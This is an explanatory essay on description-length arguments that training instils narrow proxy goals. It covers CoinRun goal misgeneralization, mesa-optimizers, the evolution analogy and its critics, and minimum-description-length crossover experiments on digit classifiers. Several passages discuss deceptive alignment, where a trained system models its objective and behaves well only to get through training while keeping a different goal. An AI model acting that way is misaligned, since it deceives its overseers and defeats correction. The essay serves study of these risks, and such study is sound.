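# Description-length arguments that training instils narrow proxies before the full objective

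## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Researchers in the field use description-length arguments to predict which goal a system will end up with when many different goals can earn it the same score during training. According to these arguments, goals that take fewer bits to write down have an advantage. If the designers score something complicated, and a short, crude rule usually agrees with it, training should find the crude rule first and may never replace it.

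The simplest case is the video game CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of each level, with obstacles between it and a single coin at the far right. Touching the coin is the only source of reward. An agent can earn the full reward on every training level either by going to the coin or by going right until the level ends. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin after training, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, their agents generally ran to the end of the level without collecting it.

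### Goals, proxies and world models

The *base objective* is what the training process scores, which in CoinRun is the reward for touching the coin. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to pursue. The two coincide in CoinRun, but they can differ, as when a company wants a chatbot to give true answers but scores it by how much users like them. A *proxy* is a goal or rule that mostly agrees with the base objective in training but can diverge from it elsewhere, as "go right" does from "get the coin". A *distinguishing example* is a case in which the proxy and the base objective require different outputs, such as a training level with the coin on the left.

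The best-known form of the argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper concerns a narrower case than rules in general, in which a trained network itself searches through possible plans and picks the ones that rank high on some objective represented inside it. Such a network is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is called the mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it has no objective in this sense because it doesn't search. Nobody writes the mesa-objective; it is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training.

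The description-length part of the argument doesn't depend on the search. An image classifier that relies on the wrong feature raises the same problem. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, explains the 2019 paper's idea with a network that sorts cats from dogs by the rule "white means dog". The rule worked on the training pictures, which were the only cases where it had to agree with the designers' rule.

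A system's *world model* is the part that represents how the world works, as distinct from what the system pursues. A CoinRun agent's world model would include how far it can jump and which obstacles kill it. An agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right both need nearly all of this knowledge, so an agent can play skilfully while pursuing the wrong goal. The division between world model and goal is an idealisation, because a neural network need not store them separately. However, Langosco and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, at least allows a formal distinction between the two.

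Several goals fit the training levels equally well, so something other than the score must determine which one training produces. The proposed factor is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of a learning process to favour solutions with short descriptions among those that fit the data.

### Length in bits

The *description length* of something is the number of bits it takes to specify it in a stated code. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives examples using strings of 10,000 binary digits. One string repeats 0001 throughout. A program that loops 2,500 times, printing 0001 each time, takes about 350 bits at eight bits a character. Another string records tosses of a fair coin. The shortest program for it almost certainly has to spell out the whole string, so the program is about as long as the string. Rules and goals have description lengths too,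 because a program can compute a rule as well as print a string. The length of the shortest possible program is called Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute it in general, so experiments use stand-ins based on practical compression methods.

A description length in bits converts to a probability. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a small code with four codewords: 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a stream of them without separators. Every code with this property obeys the Kraft inequality: the sum of 2^-L over all the codewords, where L is a codeword's length in bits, is at most 1. For this code the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Positive numbers that add up to no more than 1 can serve as probabilities, so a rule with a description of L bits gets a prior weight (its weight before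 any data come in) of 2^-L. The conversion also works in reverse, so code lengths and probability weights are interchangeable up to rounding (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026).

Suppose "go right" has the codeword 0 and "get the coin" has the codeword 110. Each bit halves a rule's prior weight, so the weights are 1/2 and 1/8, and the odds are four to one in favour of going right. A learner that follows Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by how well the rule predicts the data. Both rules predict equally well on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, so the odds are still four to one after a million such levels. If the codewords differed in length by twenty bits instead of two, the odds would be about a million to one.

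The codewords in that example were arbitrary, and swapping them would have favoured the coin. This arbitrariness is a problem for the argument. Grünwald points out that the same hypothesis can have a very long description in one code and a short one in another. The invariance theorem is a partial remedy. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest programs for the same object differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. That number hardly matters for a very long object, but it can be far larger than the difference between two rules a few dozen bits apart, since a translator may run to thousands of bits.

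Calling a goal simple means little without specifying a code, and the code that matters for training is the one implicit in the network and its training procedure. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) states that description length is relative to the learner, and that a learning algorithm can have arbitrary prior knowledge about the task built into it. For example, a network that has already learned to recognise coins from photographs needs a shorter description of "coin" than one that starts from raw pixels.

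Small neural networks favour short descriptions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that learn Boolean functions, which turn a few binary inputs into one binary output. With seven inputs there are 128 possible input patterns and 2^128 possible functions. In an experiment reported in the paper's 2023 preprint, the researchers set a network's parameters at random a hundred million times and recorded which function each setting produced. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity K rose, much like the 2^-K weighting. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects cancel and a random network is about as likely to compute a complex function as a simple one. Any particular simple function is still far more likely than any particular complex one.

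The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 patterns. In the networks with the strong bias, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target function that supplied the labels. This is a small-scale example of the proxy argument, in which a shorter rule fits everything in training but goes wrong elsewhere. Engineers have good reason to keep the bias, because networks with a weaker version of it did significantly worse on unseen patterns when the target was simple. However, these are toy functions, and the complexity measured is that of a table of inputs and outputs. Claiming that goals inside a large agent follow the same rule goes beyond this result.

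Much of the later dispute depends on another measure, *conditional description length*, which is the number of extra bits it takes to specify something when something else is already available. The coin-toss string takes about 10,000 bits to specify by itself. Given a library of 1,024 such strings that includes it, specifying it takes only ten bits plus a short fixed instruction to look it up. Grünwald and Vitányi set out the chain rule that connects the two measures. Under this rule, describing two things together takes as many bits, to within a constant, as describing one of them and then describing the other with the help of that description.

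For an AI system, the two things are a world model and a goal. If the system needs the world model anyway, its goal adds only its conditional length to the total description. A goal that needs a very long description on its own may need only a short one given the world model.

### Four premises

The argument that starts from Hubinger and colleagues' paper has four premises, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the next.

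1. The full base objective has a longer description than some of its proxies.
2. The full objective takes more data to pin down.
3. Training therefore reaches a proxy first.
4. What training reaches first tends to stay.

The paper supports the claim about length by counting goals. A great many goals agree with the base objective on the training data, but few of them agree with it everywhere. Because the goals that agree only on the training data are more numerous, they are more likely to include short ones. The paper therefore predicts that "in most cases" several proxies will be simpler than any faithful goal. It adds that a faithful goal needs an especially long description when the system's inputs reveal little about the objective, because the system must then contain the missing information from the start.

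The large number of rival goals makes it more plausible, but does not show, that one of them is shorter than the faithful goal and still scores well. If lengths were assigned at random to a thousand goals with equal scores, only one of them faithful, the faithful goal would be the shortest one time in a thousand. But lengths aren't random. Most rivals to "get the coin" add an exception to it, such as "get the coin unless the level has exactly seven crates" or "get the coin unless the sky is green", so they are longer than the original in any ordinary code. The rivals that matter leave something out, as "go right" leaves out the coin. Whether such a rule exists and still scores well depends on the task. The paper claims only that the faithful system's description "may be greater".

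The claim about data starts from the fact that training scores what a system does and has no direct access to the goal behind it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, in a world where nothing else turns on the lamp. The reward depends on the lamp, but an agent that pursues lamplight and an agent that pursues button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The training data do show that the lamp is what counts, because each reward comes after a ten-second delay. But this information doesn't change what either agent does, so both get the same score.

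Examples that distinguish the full objective from the proxy would help in the lamp world and in CoinRun, but more data of the same kind would not. A longer objective should need more of these examples. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the difficulty grows exponentially with the objective's length, because for each shorter rival, the data must include a situation where it fails. Marty and colleagues approach the same trade-off by adding the bits for the rule to the bits for correcting its mistakes on the data. The *crossover point* is the amount of data at which a longer, more accurate rule gives a shorter total description than a simpler one. "Go right" makes no mistakes on the original CoinRun levels, so no number of those levels would reach the crossover point.

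The paper gives a separate argument for the order of learning. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each parameter in the direction that improves the score, given the current values of the others. If a component improves the score only in combination with several others, training does not reinforce it until those others exist. Components with few dependencies should therefore tend to appear before those with many.

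A cleaning robot could pursue either dust in its vacuum bag or a clean room. To pursue the dust, it needs a component that predicts how its movements fill the bag. To pursue the clean room by way of the dust, it also needs a component that relates dust in the bag to the state of the room. This second component is useless until the robot can collect dust. If the computation divides this neatly, a faithful goal requires strictly more components than the proxy, and step-by-step improvement reaches the proxy sooner. The paper states this condition and calls the argument informal. The argument is about dependencies and doesn't follow from the one about length, because a short description could still have many dependencies.

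Both lines of reasoning include hedges that later retellings can omit. The paper says that systems "might tend to start their development as proxy aligned before becoming robustly aligned". They would first become competent at pursuing proxies and then "possibly" grow more faithful. Nothing in the component argument keeps the proxy in place. The paper also treats it as plausible that, with enough training in sufficiently diverse environments, the system will eventually have to represent the base objective in full. Its main reason for expecting a wrong goal to last applies to the special case of deception. If a system behaves well only to get through training, training puts little pressure on its underlying goal to change, and the goal may "crystallize".

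Outside that case, the premise that early proxies stay depends on *path dependence*, the degree to which the end result of training depends on what the system learned early in the run. Hubinger discussed this in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* If path dependence is high, training runs can finish with very different models depending on the route each one took. If it is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cited copies of the language model BERT that were fine-tuned on identical data but sometimes generalised in completely different ways. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited "grokking", in which a network makes no apparent progress on an arithmetic task for a long time and then settles on the exact algorithm. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered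 both plausible.

Which premises matter depends on how path-dependent training is. If path dependence is low, it hardly matters that training found a proxy first, and training ends with a proxy only if it is still the shortest good fit to all the data. If path dependence is high, a proxy could persist even after the data had come to favour something better. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a prevailing but mostly implicit view of reinforcement learning, in which later policies refine and add to earlier ones. The paper argues for an opposing view, so even the usual account of how an agent develops is open to dispute.

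### The reply, and two ways to hold an objective

The main reply is that the full objective may be long, but a goal doesn't have to contain it. A capable system needs a detailed world model to do its tasks, and that model may already represent the objective, for instance because it represents people and what they ask for. The goal then needs only a *pointer*, a short reference to a concept already stored in the world model. The fair comparison is between conditional description lengths, given the world model. By that measure, the objective may take only a few more bits than a proxy, or even fewer, depending on the length of the pointer. The argument about components is also weaker if the system learns the parts that a faithful goal depends on while learning about the world, before it has any settled goal.

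Hubinger and colleagues had already described the distinction this reply relies on, which they credit to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. It separates two ways a base objective can enter a system. With *internalisation*, training adjusts the system's own goal until it robustly matches the base objective. With *modelling*, information about the base objective enters the world model, and the goal may remain something else. That information can come through the system's inputs, such as documents it reads, as well as through changes to its parameters. A CoinRun agent could in principle represent exactly where the coin is, and even that reaching it earns the reward, and still have "go right" as its goal.

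A system that models the objective may use that model in either of two ways. Its goal may come to point to the model, so that it pursues the objective as it understands it, which the paper calls corrigible alignment. Or it may consult the model to find out which behaviour scores well, and behave that way to serve some other goal, which the paper calls deceptive alignment.

The authors note that both the pointer route and the deceptive one may have a shorter description than internalisation, because the system can pick up parts of the objective from its surroundings instead of carrying a complete copy. A preference for short descriptions could therefore favour modelling the objective over internalising it, without favouring faithful use of the model over deceptive use. The authors are wary of the pointer route because a goal can't point to a model of the objective until the model exists. They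 think a system with such a model is likely to turn deceptive if its goal extends beyond the next parameter update and it expects the pressure of training to end.

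## Why evolution gave animals drives instead of the goal of reproduction

A goal can't point to a model of the objective before that model exists. Human evolution is the usual example of goals that formed before such a model did. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists measure an animal's success at this by its *inclusive fitness*, which counts its own offspring plus the extra offspring it helps its relatives have, weighted by how closely related they are. A full sister's extra offspring count half as much as the animal's own, because she has a 50% chance of sharing any particular genetic variant.

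Inclusive fitness is evolution's base objective, and drives such as hunger, lust and the avoidance of pain are proxies for it. Evolution has no intended goal because nobody designed it. For most of human history these drives matched fitness well, but they now also lead people to have sex with contraception and to eat more sugar than is good for them. Hubinger and colleagues use the case to introduce their idea of a trained system with its own objective. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can exist, but they warn in a footnote that the analogy won't stand up to intense scrutiny.

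### Drives came before planning

The standard explanation of the mismatch comes from *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), an essay by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. An animal that eats sugary food in autumn can store the calories as fat, which helps it survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. No animal before the ancestors of humans could have foreseen this chain of events, but none needed to. If a gene made sweet food rewarding, the animals that carried it ate more sweet food and left more young, so the gene spread. Each animal only had to learn how to get the next apple off the tree, and the reward followed its behaviour closely enough for it to learn this.

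In *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander describes an even earlier stage, when selection produced fixed behaviours such as growing towards light or mating with anything that has a red dot on its back. Later, selection produced animals with drives, which could work out how to satisfy those drives in new surroundings. The genome doesn't specify opening a fridge to get cheese, but a hungry person soon learns to do it.

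The ability to plan across many kinds of problem evolved last, in human ancestors that already had a working set of rewards. Yudkowsky argues that a relatively simple change could make these brains plan how to get the existing rewards, while making them plan for fitness would have meant rebuilding the whole system of motivation.

A creature that cared only about fitness is possible in principle, but it would need a great deal of knowledge to do without other drives. It wouldn't need hunger if it knew that starving animals don't reproduce, or curiosity if it knew that exploring its surroundings tends to be useful. Biologists have understood reciprocal altruism (helping others who are likely to return the favour) and costly signalling (showing off in ways that are hard to fake) only within the last century. An early human who had the goal of maximising fitness but none of this knowledge would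 have done badly. An engineer might have put in the goal and the knowledge together and removed the old drives, but natural selection modifies existing animals a little at a time.

This history supports the premise that training reaches a proxy first. It also fits the argument about components, since the goal of reproduction depended on abilities and knowledge that didn't exist when the drives evolved.

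### Saving computation and saving bits

Even if early humans could have pursued fitness directly, drives let them decide faster. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To have a reason not to stub its toe, this child would have to realise that the injury would slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip this reasoning. Selection over many generations had already given people drives for things that promote fitness, so they could focus on how to get those things.

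The advantage depends on a fairly stable, though not perfect, relationship between the proxy and the objective, because better planning can make up for some error in the target. The paper predicts that the pressure towards proxies will grow as the environment becomes more complex, since there is more to work out and there are more candidate proxies. It also warns that penalising an AI system for slow computation might discourage it from searching through plans at all, but if it searches anyway, the penalty favours goals that are quick to evaluate.

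The paper's other argument, about description length, is that everything selection builds into a brain has to pass through the genome. The genome has about three billion bases, each one of four letters. That is two bits per base, or about six billion bits (750 megabytes) in total. Yudkowsky and Soares give the 750-megabyte figure in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that much of the genome is repetitive and that selection on human ancestors could add only a few bits per generation.

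Because the genome has so little room, it matters how long a goal's description is. Animals sense food and pain directly, so a drive to seek food or avoid pain can have a short description. Nothing early humans could see or touch revealed that DNA existed or how their actions affected their fitness. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a human who pursued fitness would have needed a model of DNA and of the many things that affect fitness, all of it encoded in the genome.

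Conditional on what the senses supplied, pain had a short description and inclusive fitness had a long one, because early humans had no access to the concept of fitness. This is good support for the premise that the full objective takes more bits than its proxies, but only for a learner that also lacks the concept of its objective. For someone who already knows some biology, the description of inclusive fitness isn't especially long.

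A goal can save bits without saving computation, or the reverse. In chess, "checkmate the opponent" takes very few bits to add to the rules of the game, but finding the move that best serves it can take an enormous amount of computation. A book of recommended opening moves takes many more bits but hardly any computation to use. Drives are partly like the opening book. Separate drives for food, warmth, sex and company could easily take more bits than a single reference to fitness, if the brain had a concept of fitness to refer to. The argument from bits would then lose most of its force, but the argument from computation would not, because a child who stubbed a toe would still have to work out how the injury could affect its number of descendants.

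However, saving computation doesn't require the proxies to be goals. Yudkowsky describes an alternative design in which the organism is born believing that fatty foods usually promote fitness. It would decide what to eat as quickly as an animal that likes fat. It would also stop eating fat on learning that the belief was no longer true, which people with a taste for fat find hard. The need for speed therefore explains why animals have ready-made answers, but not why those answers are desires instead of beliefs. They are desires because animals lack the concept of fitness, and a belief about what promotes fitness is no use to an animal that can't represent it.

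### Learning about fitness did not change the drives

People have had the concept of inclusive fitness for several decades, but Alexander points out that knowing what the sex drive is for doesn't turn it into a wish to reproduce. He wants children, but he doesn't want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks, which would spread his genes much further.

Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, uses a series of hypothetical offers to test whether people value genetic fitness itself. One offer is to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. Another is to kill you and use your atoms to make something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept both. Many people care deeply about their children, but Soares doubts that they care about their children's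 genomes. If the children could move to silicon, few parents would think that most of what mattered had been lost.

Soares separates this claim from a more contentious one, that a future run by AIs that valued goodness only as much as humans value fitness would not be very good. Only the weaker claim matters here, and it agrees with evolutionary psychology. According to a comment under the post, earlier biologists often modelled animals as fitness maximisers but treated this as a simplification. In the late 1980s Leda Cosmides and John Tooby replaced that model with the view that animals have many separate adaptations, each tracking something associated with fitness, such as food, mates or territory.

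Humans therefore show that a mind can model the objective that shaped it without adopting that objective. They are much weaker evidence that an early proxy survives further training. Only a few generations have lived since biologists worked out what that objective was, and natural selection, which adds a handful of bits per generation, could not have changed much in that time.

Before reliable contraception, wanting sex and wanting offspring led to much the same behaviour, so few examples distinguished the two and there was little selection pressure to replace the first with the second. Such examples are now common, but only recently. Evolution therefore shows that a proxy can last when hardly any examples distinguish it from the objective, but not how many would be enough to remove it.

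Some writers deny that evolution failed. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that human intelligence was a huge success by evolution's measure because it led to far more humans. If intelligent species commonly drifted away from reproduction, we should find traces of some that died out, such as ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* is also optimistic, arguing that if the analogy with evolution holds, AIs should be more likely to do what training selected them to do.

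Both arguments concern results, while the description-length argument concerns what the system is pursuing. If hunger and lust were good proxies, we would expect the population to grow. Similarly, a CoinRun agent that runs right is doing what training selected it to do, and it collects every coin as long as the coins stay where they were in training. In the discussion published as *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, a reader asked Cannell about a single superintelligent AI that cared about human welfare only as much as a random person cares about having the most descendants. Cannell didn't count that as a success in expectation. His optimism depends partly on there being many AIs with different goals, whose slight concern for humanity would add up while their selfish aims conflicted.

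### Quintin Pope's case against the analogy

A more basic objection, made by the alignment researcher Quintin Pope in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), is that evolution and AI training work too differently for us to learn much about one from the other. Pope studies how human values form. Ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not favour reward circuits that would make people value it. It would have been an enormous coincidence if circuits selected for other purposes had produced that value once the concept appeared. Pope compares this to steering a plane to an unknown airport when you can control only the shape of the fuselage at takeoff.

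Pope also argues that the usual comparison between evolution and training matches up the wrong parts. The genome sets up how a brain learns, much as training code sets up how a network learns. What a person learns is stored mainly in the connections between neurons, which correspond to the network's weights. Selection acts on the genome, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the weights. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) roughly estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while selection would make one small adjustment to the genome. Most of what each animal learned is lost when it dies, although human culture preserves some of it.

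On this view, ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs, with similar starting points and different data. No individual was trained on the savannah and then moved to a world with ice cream. Modern people like ice cream because their reward circuits respond when they eat it, so the lesson for AI developers is to avoid rewarding bad behaviour. Pope accepts that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

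The objection rules out a direct comparison between humans entering the modern world and an AI leaving training, but it is a weaker objection to the sugar example. Selection put the link between sweetness and reward in the genome, and that link tracked fitness better in one environment than in another. But the closest counterpart to the link in AI is the reward function, which developers choose. The mismatch between sweetness and fitness then resembles a gap between the base objective and the intended goal, while the description-length argument is about the gap between the base objective and what the system learns to pursue.

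Pope goes further and says we shouldn't cite evolution even as an illustration once we know what caused its outcome and that AI development lacks that cause. He says this about the "sharp left turn", a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities that alignment methods fail to keep up with. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. That is a fair complaint about the ban on illustrations, but it doesn't supply the missing mechanism that a prediction about gradient descent needs.

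Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent differ but think the differences make matters worse. In their view, our ancestors benefited from looking friendly, and a simple way for genes to achieve this was to make them actually friendly. The genome had no room for complete instructions for faking friendliness. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly and can learn a vast number of conversational patterns, so the simple solution is less necessary. A model can learn to predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

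This reply is awkward for the description-length argument because, in the example of friendship, pressure for short descriptions produced the genuine trait, and the danger comes from having room for a longer description. The reply also depends on selection favouring simplicity much more strongly than gradient descent does. Pope disputes this, seeing no particular reason why one method should find simpler functions than the other if both trained the same kind of network. He also thinks gradient descent already has a very strong simplicity bias. The experiments with Boolean functions support him on the strength of that bias, at least in small networks, but they don't compare it with that of selection acting on genomes.

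### Social status and the missing test of pointers

Evolution may have got people to want one abstract thing, social status. Eli Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024) argues that many people pursue status itself and not just a fixed set of sights and sensations that used to go with it. The signs of status vary enormously between cultures, yet people learn to recognise them and may plan a career over decades to acquire them. People even seek prestige on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. Tyre contrasts this with male sexual preferences, which respond to visible signs of fertility and persist when a man learns that a woman is infertile.

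In a restatement added in January 2026, Tyre agreed that evolution had failed to align humans with inclusive fitness. The example is evidence against only one explanation of the failure, that evolution can't instil any goal more abstract than what the senses detect. If Tyre is right, a small genome can attach motivation to a concept each person learns later, which is close to what the pointer reply requires.

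Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, explains the same behaviour differently in a reply to the post. He proposes an inborn reward that responds to other people's feelings about us, especially those of friends and people we admire. The reward would begin with face-to-face contact and spread to similar situations, including online ones, so the genome would never have to identify status itself. Byrnes thinks this method works for certain social matters but could not work for an arbitrary concept like inclusive fitness.

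Another commenter observes that Tyre's evidence shows people using their models of the world to plan for the long term, but not that they are aiming at one precise target. We can check whether people pursue fitness because theory defines it, but nobody has defined status independently of what people turn out to seek. Tyre had himself raised the worry that he was defining the target to fit what people ended up pursuing. The example makes it more plausible that a short genome can produce flexible, far-sighted goals, but whether it can direct them at a chosen concept remains unclear.

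People could learn about status from experience while selection was still shaping their motives, but they could not learn about fitness that way. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* notes that a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, can by contrast give an excellent definition of inclusive fitness on request. Developers also train models on documents that describe the values the models are meant to have, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The essay presents dog breeding as a better analogy for training, because breeders, like developers, choose what to reward. Dogs have become much more comfortable with people than wolves are, although the dog genome contains no concept of what humans want from a companion. The essay adds that a model may understand its developers' intentions without being motivated by them.

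The example of evolution can't show whether that understanding makes a faithful goal easier to instil. The pointer reply is about a learner that already has the concept while training is still adjusting its goals. Human drives formed before anyone had the concept of fitness, so both sides would expect those drives not to point to it. A fair test would need many generations of selection on people who understood inclusive fitness from the start. Yudkowsky grants that a billion more years of natural selection might produce creatures that care only about inclusive fitness.

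## How much data it takes for a complex rule to beat a simple one

Researchers can use neural networks to measure how many distinguishing examples it takes to remove a proxy, which they can't do with human evolution. They can train one network on a hundred examples, another on a thousand and another on ten thousand, and check which rule each has learned. If networks tend to learn rules with short descriptions, it should be possible to predict how much data they need to learn a more accurate rule instead of a simple one.

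### The two-part code

Suppose you and a colleague have the same set of pictures, and you want to send your colleague the correct label for each one in as few bits as possible. You could use a *two-part code*, which consists of a rule for working out the labels followed by corrections for the pictures it mislabels. An accurate rule takes more bits to send than a crude one, but it needs fewer bits of correction per picture.

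The cost of the corrections depends on the probabilities that the rule gives. If a rule gives the correct label a probability of q, sending that label costs log2(1/q) bits. This comes to one bit if q is 50%, 0.0145 bits if q is 99% and 6.6 bits if q is 1%. Labels may also be partly random, and every rule has to pay for that randomness. It makes no difference to the comparison between rules, so Marty and colleagues leave it out and count only the excess bits, which a rule wastes because its probabilities differ from the true ones. For a rule p and a dataset of N examples, the total is

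total(p) = L(p) + N × k(p)

where L(p) is the rule's description length and k(p) is its average number of excess bits per example. The theory treats a neural network as if it picked the rule with the smallest total.

The description length is a fixed cost, while the cost of the corrections grows with the dataset. With little data, the short rule wins even if it is often wrong. To find the crossover point N*, set the totals for the full rule and the proxy equal to each other and solve for N:

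N* = (L_full − L_proxy) / (k_proxy − k_full)

The numerator is the extra length of the full rule, and the denominator is the number of bits it saves per example. The Bayesian calculation for CoinRun gives the same answer, because each bit a rule saves on the data doubles its weight, which offsets one extra bit of length. The two rules have equal weight at N*.

### A rule that is 200 bits longer

Suppose the full rule is 200 bits longer than the proxy and always right, while the proxy is wrong on a share a of the examples. Suppose also that the proxy is calibrated, so it gives its own answers a probability of 1 − a. It then wastes an average of H(a) bits per example, where H is the binary entropy:

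H(a) = a log2(1/a) + (1 − a) log2(1/(1 − a))

If the proxy errs on 1% of examples, encoding its errors takes 0.0664 + 0.0144 = 0.0808 bits per example. If the complex rule takes 200 more bits to describe than the proxy, the two break even at 200 / 0.0808, or about 2,475 examples.

| Share of examples the proxy gets wrong | Bits wasted per example | Crossover point | Distinguishing examples by then |
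|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | about 430 | about 43 |
| 1% | 0.081 | about 2,475 | about 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | about 17,500 | about 18 |
| 0% | 0 | never | 0 |

The total amount of data needed varies enormously between these cases, but the number of distinguishing examples needed changes little. That number falls slightly as such examples become rarer, because a calibrated proxy is more confident when it is seldom wrong, so each mistake takes more bits to encode. A developer who raised the share of distinguishing examples from 0.1% to 1% would need about a seventh as much data. But if the proxy never makes a mistake in training, as with "go right" on the original CoinRun levels, its total description length is still exactly 200 bits shorter after a billion examples.

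The proxy does best when its probabilities are calibrated. If it were wrong 1% of the time but gave its answers a probability of 99.9%, it would use about 0.101 extra bits per example, and the complex rule would overtake it after about 1,980 examples. If it were completely certain, its first mistake would take infinitely many bits to encode.

Label noise increases the amount of data the full rule needs to beat the proxy, because the examples that distinguish the two become harder to tell apart from labelling mistakes. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random. The full rule then disagrees with 10% of the labels, and the proxy that errs on 1% of cases disagrees with 10.8%. The full rule now saves only H(0.108) − H(0.1), or about 0.025 bits per example, so the crossover point rises from 2,475 examples to about 8,000.

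The 200-bit difference in length is an assumption, and the crossover point is proportional to it. If the system already represents the objective and can point to it, the difference may be much smaller.

### Digits with misleading colours

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on pictures of handwritten digits, which the network has to classify as below 5 or at least 5. The pictures come from two groups, called environments. In one, low digits are green and high digits are red. In the other, the colours are reversed. Some versions of the task also have a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels down the right-hand edge. Each environment has its own bank of watermark patterns, so a network that has memorised them can identify a picture's environment and then infer the label from the colour, without using the digit's shape.

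The first experiment has no watermarks, and the shape of the digit always gives the right label. Three quarters of the pictures come from the environment with green low digits, so the rule "red means high" is right 75% of the time. Encoding the labels with that rule takes H(0.25), or about 0.81, more bits per picture than encoding them with the shape rule. Even a shape rule 5,000 bits longer than the colour rule would therefore give a shorter total description after about 6,200 pictures.

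To predict the actual crossover, the researchers needed the description length of "recognise the digit by its shape", a rule nobody can write down in full. They estimated it by *prequential coding*. Imagine again that you are sending labels to a colleague, but this time you both start with the same untrained network instead of using a rule you send. You send the first label, and you both train the network on it. You then use the network's predictions to encode the second label, you both train on the two labels, and so on. Early labels take more bits because the network's predictions are still poor, and later ones take fewer as the predictions improve. At the end, your colleague has a trained network without your having sent it.

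The description length of the trained network is the number of extra bits you used to send labels before it had learned the rule. Suppose the first 100 labels take 1 bit each, the next 200 take 0.5 bits each, and all later labels take 0.1 bits each. The first 100 labels take 90 bits more than they would have at the final rate, and the next 200 take 80 bits more, so the description length is 170 bits. A rule is simple by this measure if the network can learn it from few examples.

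Retraining after every label would take far too long, so the researchers retrained on a series of increasingly large datasets. To measure the shape rule by itself, they shuffled the other features among the pictures so that only shape predicted the label. They did the same for each of the other features, and used the results to predict the dataset size at which the network's preferred feature would change.

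They then trained ordinary networks on the original mixture, where the features compete. To see which feature each network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test pictures and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape. The switch happened at close to the predicted amount of data. Across all versions of the task, including those with watermarks, predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.976. When the researchers made colour less predictive of the label, networks switched to shape with less data, as the formula implies.

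This is strong evidence that a fixed penalty plus a penalty per example describes how these networks select features. It is weaker evidence about description length in the ordinary sense, the length of a program. Prequential coding measures a rule's length by how much data a network needs to learn it, and the researchers then use that length to predict how much data a network needs before it uses the rule. The prediction could have failed, because they measured each feature separately and predicted what would happen when the features competed. But the experiment doesn't show that a network will learn a goal from few examples if the goal has a short definition in English or in a programming language.

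The theory also compares rules that share no features, so it predicts a sudden switch from one to the other. The real networks changed gradually and used a mixture of features near the crossover. Such mixtures are probably more common in realistic tasks, where many features are partly predictive and interact. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because every point on a prequential curve requires training a new network.

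### When more data favours the wrong rule

In the colour experiment, more data helps because the rule that the designers want is also the most accurate one. More data hurts in a second experiment, where an unwanted rule is the most accurate. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 85% of the time. They made the two environments equally common, which makes colour useless by itself, and added watermarks, with 50 patterns for each environment. Because the colours follow the flipped labels, a network that memorises all 100 patterns and combines them with colour can predict every label, including the flipped ones.

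The watermark rule saves H(0.15), or about 0.61 bits per picture, compared with the shape rule. It is also much longer, because the patterns are random and the network has to memorise each one. As predicted, networks relied on shape with a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermarks with more. The switch took more data when the bank of patterns was larger.

The watermark rule is best at predicting the labels in the training data, which is the base objective, but the shape rule is better at recognising digits, which is the intended goal. The watermark rule could fail completely with new watermarks or in a new environment. In this case, simplicity bias favours the intended goal until there is enough data for the watermark rule's better accuracy on the labels to outweigh its extra length.

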